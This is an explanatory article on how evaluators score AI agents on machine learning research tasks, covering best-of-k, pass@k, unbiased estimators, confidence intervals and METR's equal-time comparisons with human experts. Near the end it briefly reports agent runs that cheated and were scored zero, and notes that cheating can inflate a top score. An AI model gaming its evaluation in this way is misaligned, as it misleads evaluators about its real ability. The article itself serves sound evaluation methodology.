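# Best-of-k scores and single-run reliability in tests of AI agents on machine learning research

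## Why one agent gets many different scores on the same research task

Evaluators test AI agents on machine learning research by giving them working code and asking them to improve a measurable result, such as a model's accuracy or a program's speed. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that lets the model read and write files, run commands and see the results. Any score measures the model and harness together, according to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

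When an agent repeats the same research task under the same conditions, its score usually changes, sometimes from outright failure to a result better than the best published one. An evaluator with several scores can report the highest or the typical score for a single run, and the two can give opposite impressions of the same agent.

### What the agent has to do

A task consists of starting code, a goal, a scoring function and a time limit. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) uses a small task about flight delays. The agent receives a script that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, based on eight facts such as carrier, route and departure time, and must improve the model's predictions. It may change almost anything in the script, but the model must still be trained only on the 100,000 training flights. The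 agent can check its progress on another 100,000 flights. It has 40 experiments of at most two minutes each and a total of five hours of processor time.

When the agent stops, the researchers rerun its script and score the resulting model on a million flights the agent never saw. The score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The starting code scores 0.7148.

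The agent can see its validation score as it works, but the test score, which comes from hidden data, decides the outcome. The two scores can differ widely. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On average, the finished work scored 18 points higher on a 100-point scale on the cases that came with the task than on the hidden ones.

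Larger tasks keep the same format. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. Agents could run a public test as often as they liked, and a private test determined the final score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) came closer to actual research. It gave agents the code behind five recent conference papers, with each paper's proposed method removed, and the agents had to beat the older methods that remained.

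### Putting different tasks on one scale

Results in different units, such as AUC and seconds, can't be meaningfully averaged, so evaluators convert each raw result into a normalised score using two fixed points. The result of the starting code, called the baseline, usually becomes 0. The result of a reference solution, typically strong human work or an estimate of what is attainable, becomes 1. If the starting code labels 70% of images correctly and the reference solution 80%, an agent that reaches 76% scores 0.6, because it has covered six of the ten points between them, and one that reaches 81% scores 1.1.

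*MLRC-Bench* (2025), which draws its tasks from machine learning competitions, uses a scale of this kind, with the top human entry at 100. Cole and colleagues also use one, following RE-Bench, a benchmark that compares agents with human experts, but they limit scores to between 0 and 1. The 81% run would score 1.0 on their scale, and a run that made the model worse would score 0.

Other benchmarks put the fixed points elsewhere, and the same 76% then looks quite different:

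- On the scale in *AIM* (2026), a study of automated research, matching the reference earns only 0.5, so the run would score 0.3.
- Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's result by the published one and do not subtract the baseline. The run would score 0.95, and the untouched starting code would already score 0.875.
- AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes, supplies no starting code. Its zero is the worst result of any agent and its 1 is the best published result, on a logarithmic scale.

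Several of the best runs in *ResearchGym* have normalised scores above 0.9 but are still worse than methods the agent found ready-made in its starting folder. Liu and colleagues use no reference solution and instead score the share of running time saved, so a program twice as fast earns 0.5. A run that ends in broken code scores 0 on nearly all these scales, which lowers averages considerably.

### Why identical runs end differently

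A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and, at ordinary settings, picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory every run should be the same.

Runs at temperature zero still differ in practice, because rounding in parallel arithmetic and the grouping of requests on a server shift the probabilities slightly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. Within a single combination, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, and setting the temperature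 to zero did not reduce this spread.

Small differences between runs grow because what the model writes next depends on what it has already written. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. In one pair, both at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run set out to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked only in a file whose location it had assumed, and later put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

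Runs of a research task may diverge early because the agent chooses different methods. On the flight data, 95 runs completed all 40 experiments but used less than a quarter of their processor time budget, because they had settled on methods that needed little computation. Runs that used more of the budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between runs of the same agent and model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that this is only a correlation, since an agent whose search is going well may simply continue for longer.

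Execution matters at least as much as ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that separate runs on one task repeatedly produced nearly identical ideas under different names, yet their scores differed widely. On a task about processing text from materials science, two of three runs produced no valid result and the third scored 41.85 on a 100-point accuracy measure, for a mean of 13.95. In another case, a training job had crashed and its log file had stopped growing at 12:57, but the agent was still waiting at 22:13 because it assumed the output was being buffered. Other agents started compute-heavy training before checking that the code worked, or left no time for the final measurements.

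Those runs used models from 2025, and agents have run into the time limit less often since. In the tests by Cole and colleagues, the agent ended 91% of runs itself by making a final submission. Agents now mostly choose when to stop, which is another choice that can vary between runs.

Measurement noise can be very small. Retraining one finished script on the flight data changed its AUC by about 0.0002, while two runs of the same agent and model differed by 0.0147 on average. Program speed is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues saw an agent's overall score change by about 1.5 points when they timed the same programs again. By comparison, the standard deviations between fresh runs of two agents were 2.5 and 4.4 points.

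Scores also vary when the test conditions change. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between its most and least generous hardware set-ups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours instead of four, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four. Researchers should not pool scores from different set-ups, because they are not repeated draws from one distribution.

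Not every kind of task produces a wide spread. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 routine desktop computer jobs five times each and got the same score every time on 48. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports mixed results for Claude Opus 4.6 on scientific modelling problems. Gains from solid engineering, such as a stronger underlying model, recurred across runs, while gains that depended on an insight varied more. If that pattern is general, the spread will be widest on the tasks that most resemble research, but the evidence is limited to four runs on each of six problems.

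### Five scores and three questions

In the invented image task described earlier, one agent makes five attempts. One run crashes, another produces code no better than the original, and the other three reach 72%, 76% and 81%. The normalised scores, in that order, are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1.

The runs have a mean score of 0.38, a median of 0.2 and a maximum of 1.1. Both the maximum and the median are accurate, but the agent appears to beat the reference solution if only the maximum is reported, and to cover a fifth of the distance to it if only the median is. The mean doesn't represent a typical run here, since no run scored close to 0.38 and a single run accounts for more than half of the total. That is a reason to report the median alongside the mean when runs are this uneven.

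Real results can look similar. With GPT-5 as its model, the main agent in *ResearchGym* averaged 0.64 over three runs on a task about explaining predictions from time series, but its best run scored 1.07, above the published method. That was the only one of its 15 runs, over five tasks, to beat even the baseline. Newer models still show a gap between average and best scores. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Cole and colleagues tested, averages 54.6% over eight runs per task and reaches 68.3% when only the best run on each task counts. The ranking of models can also depend on which score is used. GPT-6 Astra is 2.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on the mean but a tenth of a point behind on the best of eight.

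No single number is enough because people use scores to answer different questions. One question is whether the agent can ever do the task. A single success shows that it can, so the 1.1 is the relevant figure. This was the right question for *Automating ML for Science*, which aimed to find new insights, so the best run mattered most. But such a success can be rare. In the aircraft design task, only one of 112 attempts across all fourteen models reached the top of the scale.

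Whether the agent usually succeeds depends on its failures as much as its successes, so the 0.38 and the 0.2 are the relevant figures for that question.

None of the three figures gives the score a user will end up with. A user who runs the agent once gets one of the five results and cannot know which. After five runs, the user has the 81% model but still has to identify it without access to the test scores. If the 76% model has the highest validation score, the user will probably choose that one and get a score of 0.6.

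### Names for the figures

A run, or attempt, is one complete try at a task, with a fresh start and its own time limit. The single-run score is the average score of a run, 0.38 in the example. Best-of-k is the highest true score among k independent runs, averaged over the possible sets of k runs. When k is 1, it equals the single-run score. When k is 5, it is 1.1 in the example, which has only one set of five runs. Best-of-k can never fall as k grows, so a best-of-k figure can't be interpreted without knowing k.

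When a task ends in either success or failure, there is no highest score to take, so evaluators use probabilities instead. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of its runs has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats success in a single attempt, success with retries and consistency as separate questions.

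Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail requires a threshold. Of the five hypothetical runs, one passes if the threshold is matching the reference solution, and three pass if it is improving on the starting code.

Best-of-k and pass@k both assume that someone can recognise the good run. An oracle is anything that has access to the true score of every attempt and can therefore always pick the best. An evaluator with the hidden test data can act as an oracle after the runs finish, but a user usually cannot. Without an oracle, the choice falls to a selector, which may be the validation score, a set of tests, another model acting as judge, or a person. The selected score is the true score of the attempt that the selector picks, which was 0.6 in the invented example. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports its results both for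 the submission with the agent's best validation score and for the submission with the best hidden test score.

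## Calculating best-of-k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator can estimate an agent's best-of-2 score by running the agent in pairs, keeping the higher score from each pair and averaging the results. Eight runs give only four non-overlapping pairs but 28 possible pairs, and averaging over all 28 makes fuller use of the same data. The standard formulas for pass@k and best-of-k calculate this kind of average by counting, without listing every set of k runs.

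### Tasks that end in success or failure

Suppose c of n runs succeed. Let C(n, k) stand for the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so that C(5, 2) = 10. A set of k runs contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failed runs, and there are C(n − c, k) sets of that kind. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced this estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test a model that writes short Python functions. They sampled 200 programs per problem and calculated pass@k for k up to 100.

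One of the five runs of the invented image task (0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1) matches the reference solution, so pass@2 at that threshold is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Three runs pass the lower threshold, which raises pass@2 to 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Pass@3 at the lower threshold is 1, because only two runs failed and any set of three must include a success. Pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which for three successes and k = 2 is 3/10.

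Chen and colleagues show that estimating best-of-k as 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c/n is the observed success rate, gives a result that is too low on average, and that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. With one success in five runs and k = 2, this formula gives 0.36 instead of 0.4. The corresponding formula for pass^k, (c/n)^k, is too high on average, as *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) points out. With three successes in five runs and k = 2, it gives 0.36 instead of 0.3.

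The counting formula has no such bias. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then any k of the runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, just as k new runs would. The formula averages over all sets of k runs, so its expected value is the true probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the formula, that attempts are independent and that n is reasonably large compared with k. Runs that share a memory file or start from an earlier run's code are not independent. The paper also warns against counting the separate test cases of a single submission as independent attempts.

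### Graded scores

For graded scores, sort the n results from lowest to highest and call them x(1) to x(n). The score x(i) is the best of a set when the set's other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, which happens in C(i − 1, k − 1) sets. So

best-of-k = the sum over i of x(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

With the five invented scores and k = 2, there are ten pairs. The best score is 1.1 in four of them, 0.6 in three, 0.2 in two, and 0 in one. These best scores add up to 4.4 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 6.6, and dividing by ten gives a best-of-2 of 0.66. For k = 4 there are five sets. The best score is 1.1 in four of them and 0.6 in the fifth, so best-of-4 is (4.4 + 0.6) / 5 = 1.0. For k = 5 the formula returns the maximum, 1.1. If every score is either 0 or 1, the formula becomes the one for pass@k, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

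The highest-scoring of n runs is the best in every subset that includes it, and k/n of the subsets of size k include it. Its score therefore has a weight of k/n in the best-of-k estimate, which is 40% for best-of-2 from five runs, 80% for best-of-4 from five runs, and 100% when k equals n.

### The dispute over drawing with replacement

Language researchers had already argued about the expected maximum. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) studied hyperparameter search, in which researchers train a model many times with randomly chosen settings and usually publish only the best result. It proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. In its test on classifying the sentiment of sentences, simple logistic regression had the higher expected best score for fewer than ten trials, and a neural network had the higher one for larger budgets.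 A comparison of only the best results after 50 trials would have missed this. The same mathematics applies to agents because random trials and agent runs are both independent draws from a distribution of scores.

Their estimator is based on drawing k scores from the observed ones with replacement, so the same run can be drawn more than once. The weight of x(i) becomes (i^k − (i − 1)^k) / n^k. For k = 2 and the five invented scores, the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the result is 0.604 instead of 0.66.

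It is lower because one draw in five picks the same run twice. The "best of two" is then just one run's score, which averages 0.38. Four-fifths of 0.66 plus one-fifth of 0.38 is 0.604. Repeats become more common as k grows, and the two estimates move apart:

| k | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
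| 5 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the with-replacement estimate is too low on average whenever k is above 1 and scores vary. They derived the formula without replacement as the unbiased alternative. In simulations based on real search results, the bias made the averaged estimate rank two text classifiers in the wrong order with 25 trials and k between 20 and 25.

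The original team accepted the proof but continued to recommend their own with-replacement estimate. In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues showed that the unbiased estimate varies more from one sample to the next, and that the with-replacement estimate had a lower average squared error in their simulation. They also drew samples of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real trials of each of two classifiers, and the unbiased estimate picked the wrong classifier more often.

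That last test used k equal to n, where the unbiased estimate is just the highest score in the sample, so it shows the method at its most erratic. In an example from *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023), the choice of sample mattered far more than the choice of estimator. On one sample of 25 trials, a classifier overtook its rival after 13 trials according to one estimator and after 20 according to the other. On a second sample of 25, it never overtook its rival under either estimator.

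The unbiased formula is the better default for agents because evaluators often have more runs of one agent than of another, and the bias of the with-replacement method depends on the number of runs. Suppose an agent's true single-run score is 0.38 and its true best-of-2 score is 0.66. The with-replacement method would report an average of 0.604 from five runs and 0.646 from twenty, so the agent would seem to improve only because it was run more often.

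### Why uneven agents gain most

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them. Best-of-2 therefore exceeds the average single-run score by half the average difference between two runs, whatever the distribution. On the flight data of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, that difference was 0.0147 AUC, so running twice and always choosing the better result would add about 0.007.

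With more than two runs, the gain depends on the shape of the distribution. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

best-of-k = mean + spread × m(k)

where the spread is the standard deviation between runs and m(k) is the expected highest of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its values are 0.56 for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4, 1.42 for k = 8 and 1.77 for k = 16. Each doubling of the number of runs adds less than the one before.

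If two agents both average 0.5, but the first has a spread of 0.1 and the second a spread of 0.3, their best-of-8 scores are 0.64 and 0.93. Someone who saw only the best-of-8 scores would think the second agent much stronger, though a single run of either scores 0.5 on average.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate roughly how much a model's runs vary from its published mean and best-of-k score. In the tests by Cole and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2's best of eight runs was 13.7 points above its mean, which corresponds to a typical spread of nearly 10 points within a task. Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower mean than GPT-6 Astra but not a lower best-of-eight score, so if runs are roughly normally distributed, Claude Opus 5.5's scores must have been about 2 points more spread out.

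Results from real runs often don't follow a normal distribution. The five invented scores have a standard deviation of 0.47, and the formula puts their best-of-5 at 0.93, well short of the 1.1 observed, because one run is far above the rest. The formula can also give an estimate that is too high. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) describes a computer-use agent trained five times to correct one particular mistake. It made the right correction in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases, with a reported mean of 0.53 and spread of 0.35. From these figures, the formula gives a best-of-8 of 1.03, which is impossible for a rate. In a set of ten repeats, the same researchers found signs of two clusters of results, with about a 30% chance that a single run would fall in the bad one. A mean and a spread describe such results poorly, so the counting formula, which assumes nothing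 about the shape of the distribution, is preferable whenever there are at least k runs.

### From one task to a whole benchmark

A benchmark's average success rate does not determine its pass@k. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a pass@8 of 0.996, because eight failures in a row are very rare, and a pass^8 of 0.004. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half has the same average, but its pass@8 and pass^8 are both 0.5 because repeating a run never changes the result.

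For this reason evaluators must calculate pass@k or best-of-k for each task first and then average the results, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, an average of 35%. Its pass@5 is 0.75 when calculated task by task, but putting the 35% average into 1 − (1 − p)^5 overstates it as 0.88. Using the average understates pass^5, and the error is proportionally much larger: 0.005 instead of 0.08.

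Milletarì and Kundu also compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on 507 simulated business tasks. The training raised the single-attempt success rate in all five business areas, with the largest gain in banking support, from 0.479 to 0.624. By pass@5 the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 they were almost indistinguishable, so reporting pass@20 alone would have shown almost no benefit from the training. They interpret this as evidence that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

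With graded scores, "best of k" is also ambiguous. Some evaluators run the whole benchmark k times and report the best complete pass, while others take the best run on each task and average those scores. The second figure is usually much higher, because good and bad luck on different tasks largely cancel out within one pass. For example, if a benchmark has 25 tasks, each with normally distributed scores of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3, the average score of a complete pass has a standard deviation of only 0.06. With eight runs, the best complete pass would score about 0.59, while the average of the best runs on each task would be about 0.93.

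### How many runs are enough

A single run exceeds the median best-of-8 score about 8% of the time, so an evaluator with only eight runs has an even chance of never seeing a score that high. Estimates with k close to n are therefore fragile, because they depend on one or two observations at the top of the distribution. Without the 1.1 run, the invented agent's best-of-4 would be 0.6 instead of 1.0. Any part of that top score that came from measurement noise or cheating would also enter the estimate with a weight of k/n.

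Recommendations for the number of runs, n, differ because they are meant for different estimates. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the largest possible sampling error of pass@k averaged over a benchmark's problems, and concludes that two to four times k runs per problem are enough. That rule relies on errors on separate problems partly cancelling, so it is less suitable for benchmarks with few tasks. Lourie and colleagues found that putting limits on the best-of-k of a single score distribution, without assuming its shape, takes about 6.25 times k runs at 80% confidence. For best-of-8, that means 16 to 32 runs under the first rule and 50 under the second. Long research tasks rarely get that many. With eight runs per task, a best-of-2 or best-of-3 estimate is much more reliable than a best-of-8 estimate.

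Estimating pass@k for a k larger than n requires further assumptions, because the data usually only bound it. Suppose a share q of tasks shows no success in n runs. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), the failure rate after k runs then lies between q^(k/n) and q, ignoring sampling error. If 40% of tasks have no success in five runs, pass@20 could be between 0.60 and 0.97. The low figure applies if those tasks are impossible for the agent, and the high figure if they are hard but solvable. Using the number of successes on each task narrows the range but generally doesn't reduce it to one number.

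When there are fewer than k runs, Tironi and colleagues estimate best-of-k by assuming that success rates across tasks follow a smooth curve, a mixture of Beta distributions, which they fit to the observed counts. They tested this on question sets with 80 recorded attempts per question, using only five attempts to predict the results for 60. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for the simple shortcut. On a mathematics collection with 30 questions per fit, it was 4.8, compared with 12.9. They still recommend the counting formulas whenever there are at least k runs. They tested the method only on reasoning questions with right-or-wrong answers, so its accuracy on long research tasks is unknown.

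### Confidence intervals

For a single task scored as success or failure, an interval for the success rate p can be converted directly into one for pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the Clopper-Pearson interval as one classical choice. This interval can be very wide. After no successes in five runs, the 95% interval for p extends from 0 to 0.52, and the one for pass@8 from 0 to 0.997. The counting formula gives exactly 0 here, and the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0. Milletarì and Kundu warn that neither zero proves the agent cannot do the task.

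Uncertainty is harder to estimate for graded scores. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws n runs from the observed n with replacement, recalculates the figure, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works poorly for a maximum because no redrawn sample can contain a score above the highest one observed. With the five invented runs, the bootstrap's best-of-5 is 1.1 in 67% of redraws and never higher, however likely a better run may be. In simulations with 50 runs, Tang and colleagues found that by k = 20, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time. Lourie and colleagues found that this coverage was close to its target when k was small and then fell steeply.

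Lourie and colleagues instead start from the distribution of single-run scores. They place limits around the share of runs that score below each value. They then raise these limits to the power k to get limits for the best of k runs, since the best is below a value only if all k runs are, and read off the median. They prefer the median to the mean because half of all attempts at best-of-k will do better and half worse, and because a rare, enormous score can't distort it. The guarantee is exact for continuous scores. Scores aren't continuous when agents often get exactly 0, and for those agents the researchers suggest wider limits that remain valid. Their software, opda, is free.

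When a benchmark has many tasks, redrawing the runs within each task while keeping the tasks fixed estimates how much the result would change if the agent repeated the same tasks. To estimate how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, whole tasks are redrawn, with each task's runs kept together. Redrawing both tasks and runs counts the luck of the runs twice, because each task's estimate already contains it. Redrawing runs also brings back the bias described earlier. In the invented example, the redrawn best-of-2 values centre on 0.604, although the estimate itself is 0.66.

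The worst mistake in estimating uncertainty is to pool all runs as though each came from a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts each and got an average success rate of 0.48. The correct standard error was 0.073, but pooling gave 0.025. More attempts per task shrink the pooled error further, although there are still only 20 tasks. Even correct intervals are wide on small benchmarks. With 30 tasks and five attempts each, Tironi and colleagues' intervals for k = 60 spanned 25 to 30 percentage points. With five tasks, as in *ResearchGym*, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different sets of tasks, and showing each task's results separately is more informative.

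A comparison between two agents can be much more precise than either agent's own score if both attempt the same tasks and the evaluator analyses the difference on each task. In Milletarì and Kundu's banking tasks, the scores of the two model versions had standard errors of 0.030 and 0.034, but the 0.145 gap between them had a standard error of 0.012, because hard tasks were hard for both versions.

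## Comparing agents and human experts at equal total time

An evaluator comparing an agent with human experts has to decide how many of the agent's attempts are equivalent to one human attempt. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, settled this for RE-Bench by giving both sides the same total number of hours. The evaluator may split the agent's hours into several independent runs and count only the best. This gives a best-of-k score, where k depends on how the hours are split.

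### The RE-Bench procedure

RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning problems. On each, the starting code scores 0, and a reference solution that took an expert much longer than eight hours scores 1. According to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 61 people with professional machine learning experience made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or about ten per task. METR recruited them from among job applicants, graduate students and its staff's contacts, matched them to tasks in their own field, and let them use language models for help. Their average score was 0.64.

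To score an agent, METR divided a fixed total time budget into k runs of equal length, started each run from scratch and kept the highest score. Runs of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, lasted half an hour, so its one-hour score was the better of two runs, its four-hour score the best of eight, and its eight-hour score the best of 16.

The human scores for two and eight hours came directly from the experts' attempts. METR had no human attempts longer than eight hours, so it used the better of two experts' eight-hour results as the score for 16 hours and the best of four experts' results as the score for 32 hours.

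With equal total time, the agent got more attempts than the experts. At eight hours, METR compared the best of 16 agent runs with single attempts by experts. At 32 hours, the agent would get 64 attempts if each run lasted half an hour, while the experts would get four.

On RE-Bench, the agent had the means to identify the best of its 16 runs. METR gave it one command that runs the scoring code on its current work and another that shows its earlier scores, and offered these commands only on RE-Bench tasks. The report mentions no exceptions among the seven tasks, though it doesn't list them individually. When the score is visible, a few lines of code can pick the best run. The agent still has to read its scores correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 misinterpreted its score log because of arithmetic errors.

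In another benchmark, NatureBench, agents try to beat published results from scientific papers and can submit work for scoring as often as they like. But in MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, agents never see the test score, so only someone with access to the scores can identify the best run.

METR excluded one of the seven tasks, a small experiment on scaling laws, from its best-of-k comparison. Models often did well on it by happening to pick good numbers, and METR judged that they would not have thought to try different numbers on their own. Sixteen fresh runs give sixteen guesses, so taking the best one would have credited the agent with a search it did not carry out. The same effect is present to a lesser degree in the other six tasks, which also involve some luck.

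### How the division of 32 hours changes the result

An evaluator can spend 32 hours on 64 half-hour runs or on four eight-hour runs. If scores are roughly normal, the best of 64 runs averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four averages 1.03. Suppose an agent averages 0.2 in half an hour and 0.4 in eight hours, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The expected best score is then 0.67 for the 64 short runs and 0.61 for the four long runs, even though the average long run scores twice as high as the average short run.

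The long runs score higher only if their average exceeds that of the short runs by at least 1.31 standard deviations, or 0.26 in this example. If the eight-hour average were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best of the four long runs would reach 0.71.

The effect is even stronger for pass-or-fail tasks. An agent that succeeds in 2% of its half-hour runs has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 runs, which take 32 hours in total. Four eight-hour runs take the same total time, but each would need a 28% chance of success to match that result. A reader who sees only "73% within 32 hours" cannot tell whether a single run succeeds 2% or 28% of the time.

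Some experiments, however, take too long to fit in a short run. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a set of 18 machine learning research tasks, allows a single experiment to take up to 40 minutes. If an experiment took the full 40 minutes, an agent could make 64 half-hour attempts without ever finishing it.

Brilliantov and colleagues tested agents on 29 MLE-bench competitions, keeping the total budget at six hours and varying the time limit for each run up to 12 hours. They could include a 12-hour limit because agents stopped long before reaching it, and only the time that runs actually took counted toward the budget. Single runs scored higher with longer limits, but the best-of-k score for six hours stopped improving once the limit reached about three hours. Beyond that point, agents gained about as much from longer runs as they lost from having fewer attempts.

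They also found that agents pace themselves. When they told an agent that it had a longer total budget, its score at any given hour changed, although the instructions were otherwise almost identical. An evaluator therefore can't treat the score 30 minutes into an eight-hour run as the result of a 30-minute run. The two-hour human scores on RE-Bench were also taken partway through eight-hour attempts. METR asked the experts for a good score at two hours and the best possible score at eight, and warns that pursuing both goals may have lowered both scores.

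An evaluator who tries several ways of dividing the total time into runs and reports the best one has made a further selection. Doubling the run length from half an hour up to 32 hours gives seven options. If all seven were equally good and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest estimate would be about 0.07 too high on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the run length on other tasks, or by choosing it with half of the runs and reporting the score from the other half. Publishing a separate curve for each run length also works, because readers can then see how much the score depends on the choice.

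METR chose half-hour runs for DeepSeek-V3 after a little experimentation and a look at other models' results, and it used two-hour runs for OpenAI's o1. Giving each model a run length that suits it is reasonable, since a user would do the same, but the experts' runs were fixed at eight hours.

The number of runs behind each estimate also matters, as the previous section explains. METR says it ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each task, but does not say whether each time was one half-hour run or a complete set of runs for a given budget. Five half-hour runs would be too few for even one best-of-16 score.

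### What equal hours leave out

The same total hours can take very different amounts of calendar time. An agent's 64 half-hour runs finish in half an hour on 64 machines, while one expert needs four working days to put in the same 32 hours. A comparison at equal total time leaves out this difference, which would matter to an organisation that wants an answer the same day.

Taking the best of four experts also differs from taking the best of four runs, because repeated runs of one agent differ by chance, while experts differ in ability as well. In the extreme case where each expert would get the same score every time, the best of four experts would still score well above the average, but one expert who repeated the task four times would gain nothing. In this respect, the procedure makes 32 hours of human work look too good.

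Taking the best of several eight-hour attempts makes the experts look worse in another respect, because someone with 32 hours would build on each day's work rather than start again from the original code. The best score among four people who each stopped after eight hours can't show how much that would help. METR acknowledges that its figures above eight hours might not represent what people could do with more time. The data don't show which of the two errors is larger, so the human scores at 16 and 32 hours are rough estimates, unlike the reliable eight-hour score.

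Best-of-k selection can also favour the humans. *PaperBench* (2025), a test of whether agents can replicate AI research papers, had three machine learning PhDs attempt each paper and used the best of the three as its "expert" score. After one week, only the leading person continued. The paper compared this expert score with an extended 36-hour run of o1. The agent was ahead early on, perhaps because the humans were still absorbing the paper, and the humans took the lead after 24 hours. Since the human score was a best-of-3 and the agent's was not, an average expert would have overtaken the agent later, or possibly not at all.

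Time budgets also don't account for the number of tokens a model uses, which determines part of the cost. How many tokens a model can produce in half an hour depends on how fast the company hosting it can deliver them. METR notes that its DeepSeek results depend on its provider's speed, which varied during the tests. The time limit also influenced the design of the DeepSeek-R1 agent. Because R1 reasons at length before it answers, METR used the faster DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on the agent's work.

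Systems that run for the same length of time can have very different token costs. In a 24-hour comparison by Brilliantov and colleagues, which used the same model throughout, tokens cost about $12 per task for a system that ran one long session and about $2 for a rival that kept starting fresh sessions. The graphics processor (GPU) cost between $24 and $85 for those 24 hours, so GPU time is still the larger part of the cost on tasks of this kind. With a more expensive model, or with tasks that need little hardware, tokens could easily cost more than GPU time.

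METR also discarded runs that ended in a server error. The agents probably caused some of these errors, for instance by running careless code that overloaded the machine. METR warns that excluding these runs may have inflated the agents' scores. The effect should be smaller for a best-of-k score than for an average, because a failed run rarely has the highest score.

### From percentiles to single-run success rates

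In METR's tests from early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 with eight hours per task did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* puts the newer model, R1, at the 28th percentile, but with 16 hours per task. The four-point difference therefore includes the benefit of twice as many attempts, and METR called R1 only marginally better. With 16 hours, or 32 half-hour attempts, each model roughly matched what o1 achieved in one hour.

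These percentiles already benefit greatly from luck. DeepSeek-V3's best of 16 attempts reached a level that about three-quarters of experts exceeded in a single attempt. A typical half-hour run would have ranked lower, but METR did not report its percentile.

METR then switched to measuring the share of single runs that succeed. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran each agent about eight times per task and marked each run as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, a run succeeded if it reached the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. In June 2025, METR again used eight runs per task to test six DeepSeek and Qwen models, and set the scores of runs that cheated to zero. This measure can include all seven RE-Bench tasks, even the one on scaling laws, because lucky guesses affect the success rate only in proportion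 to how often they happen.

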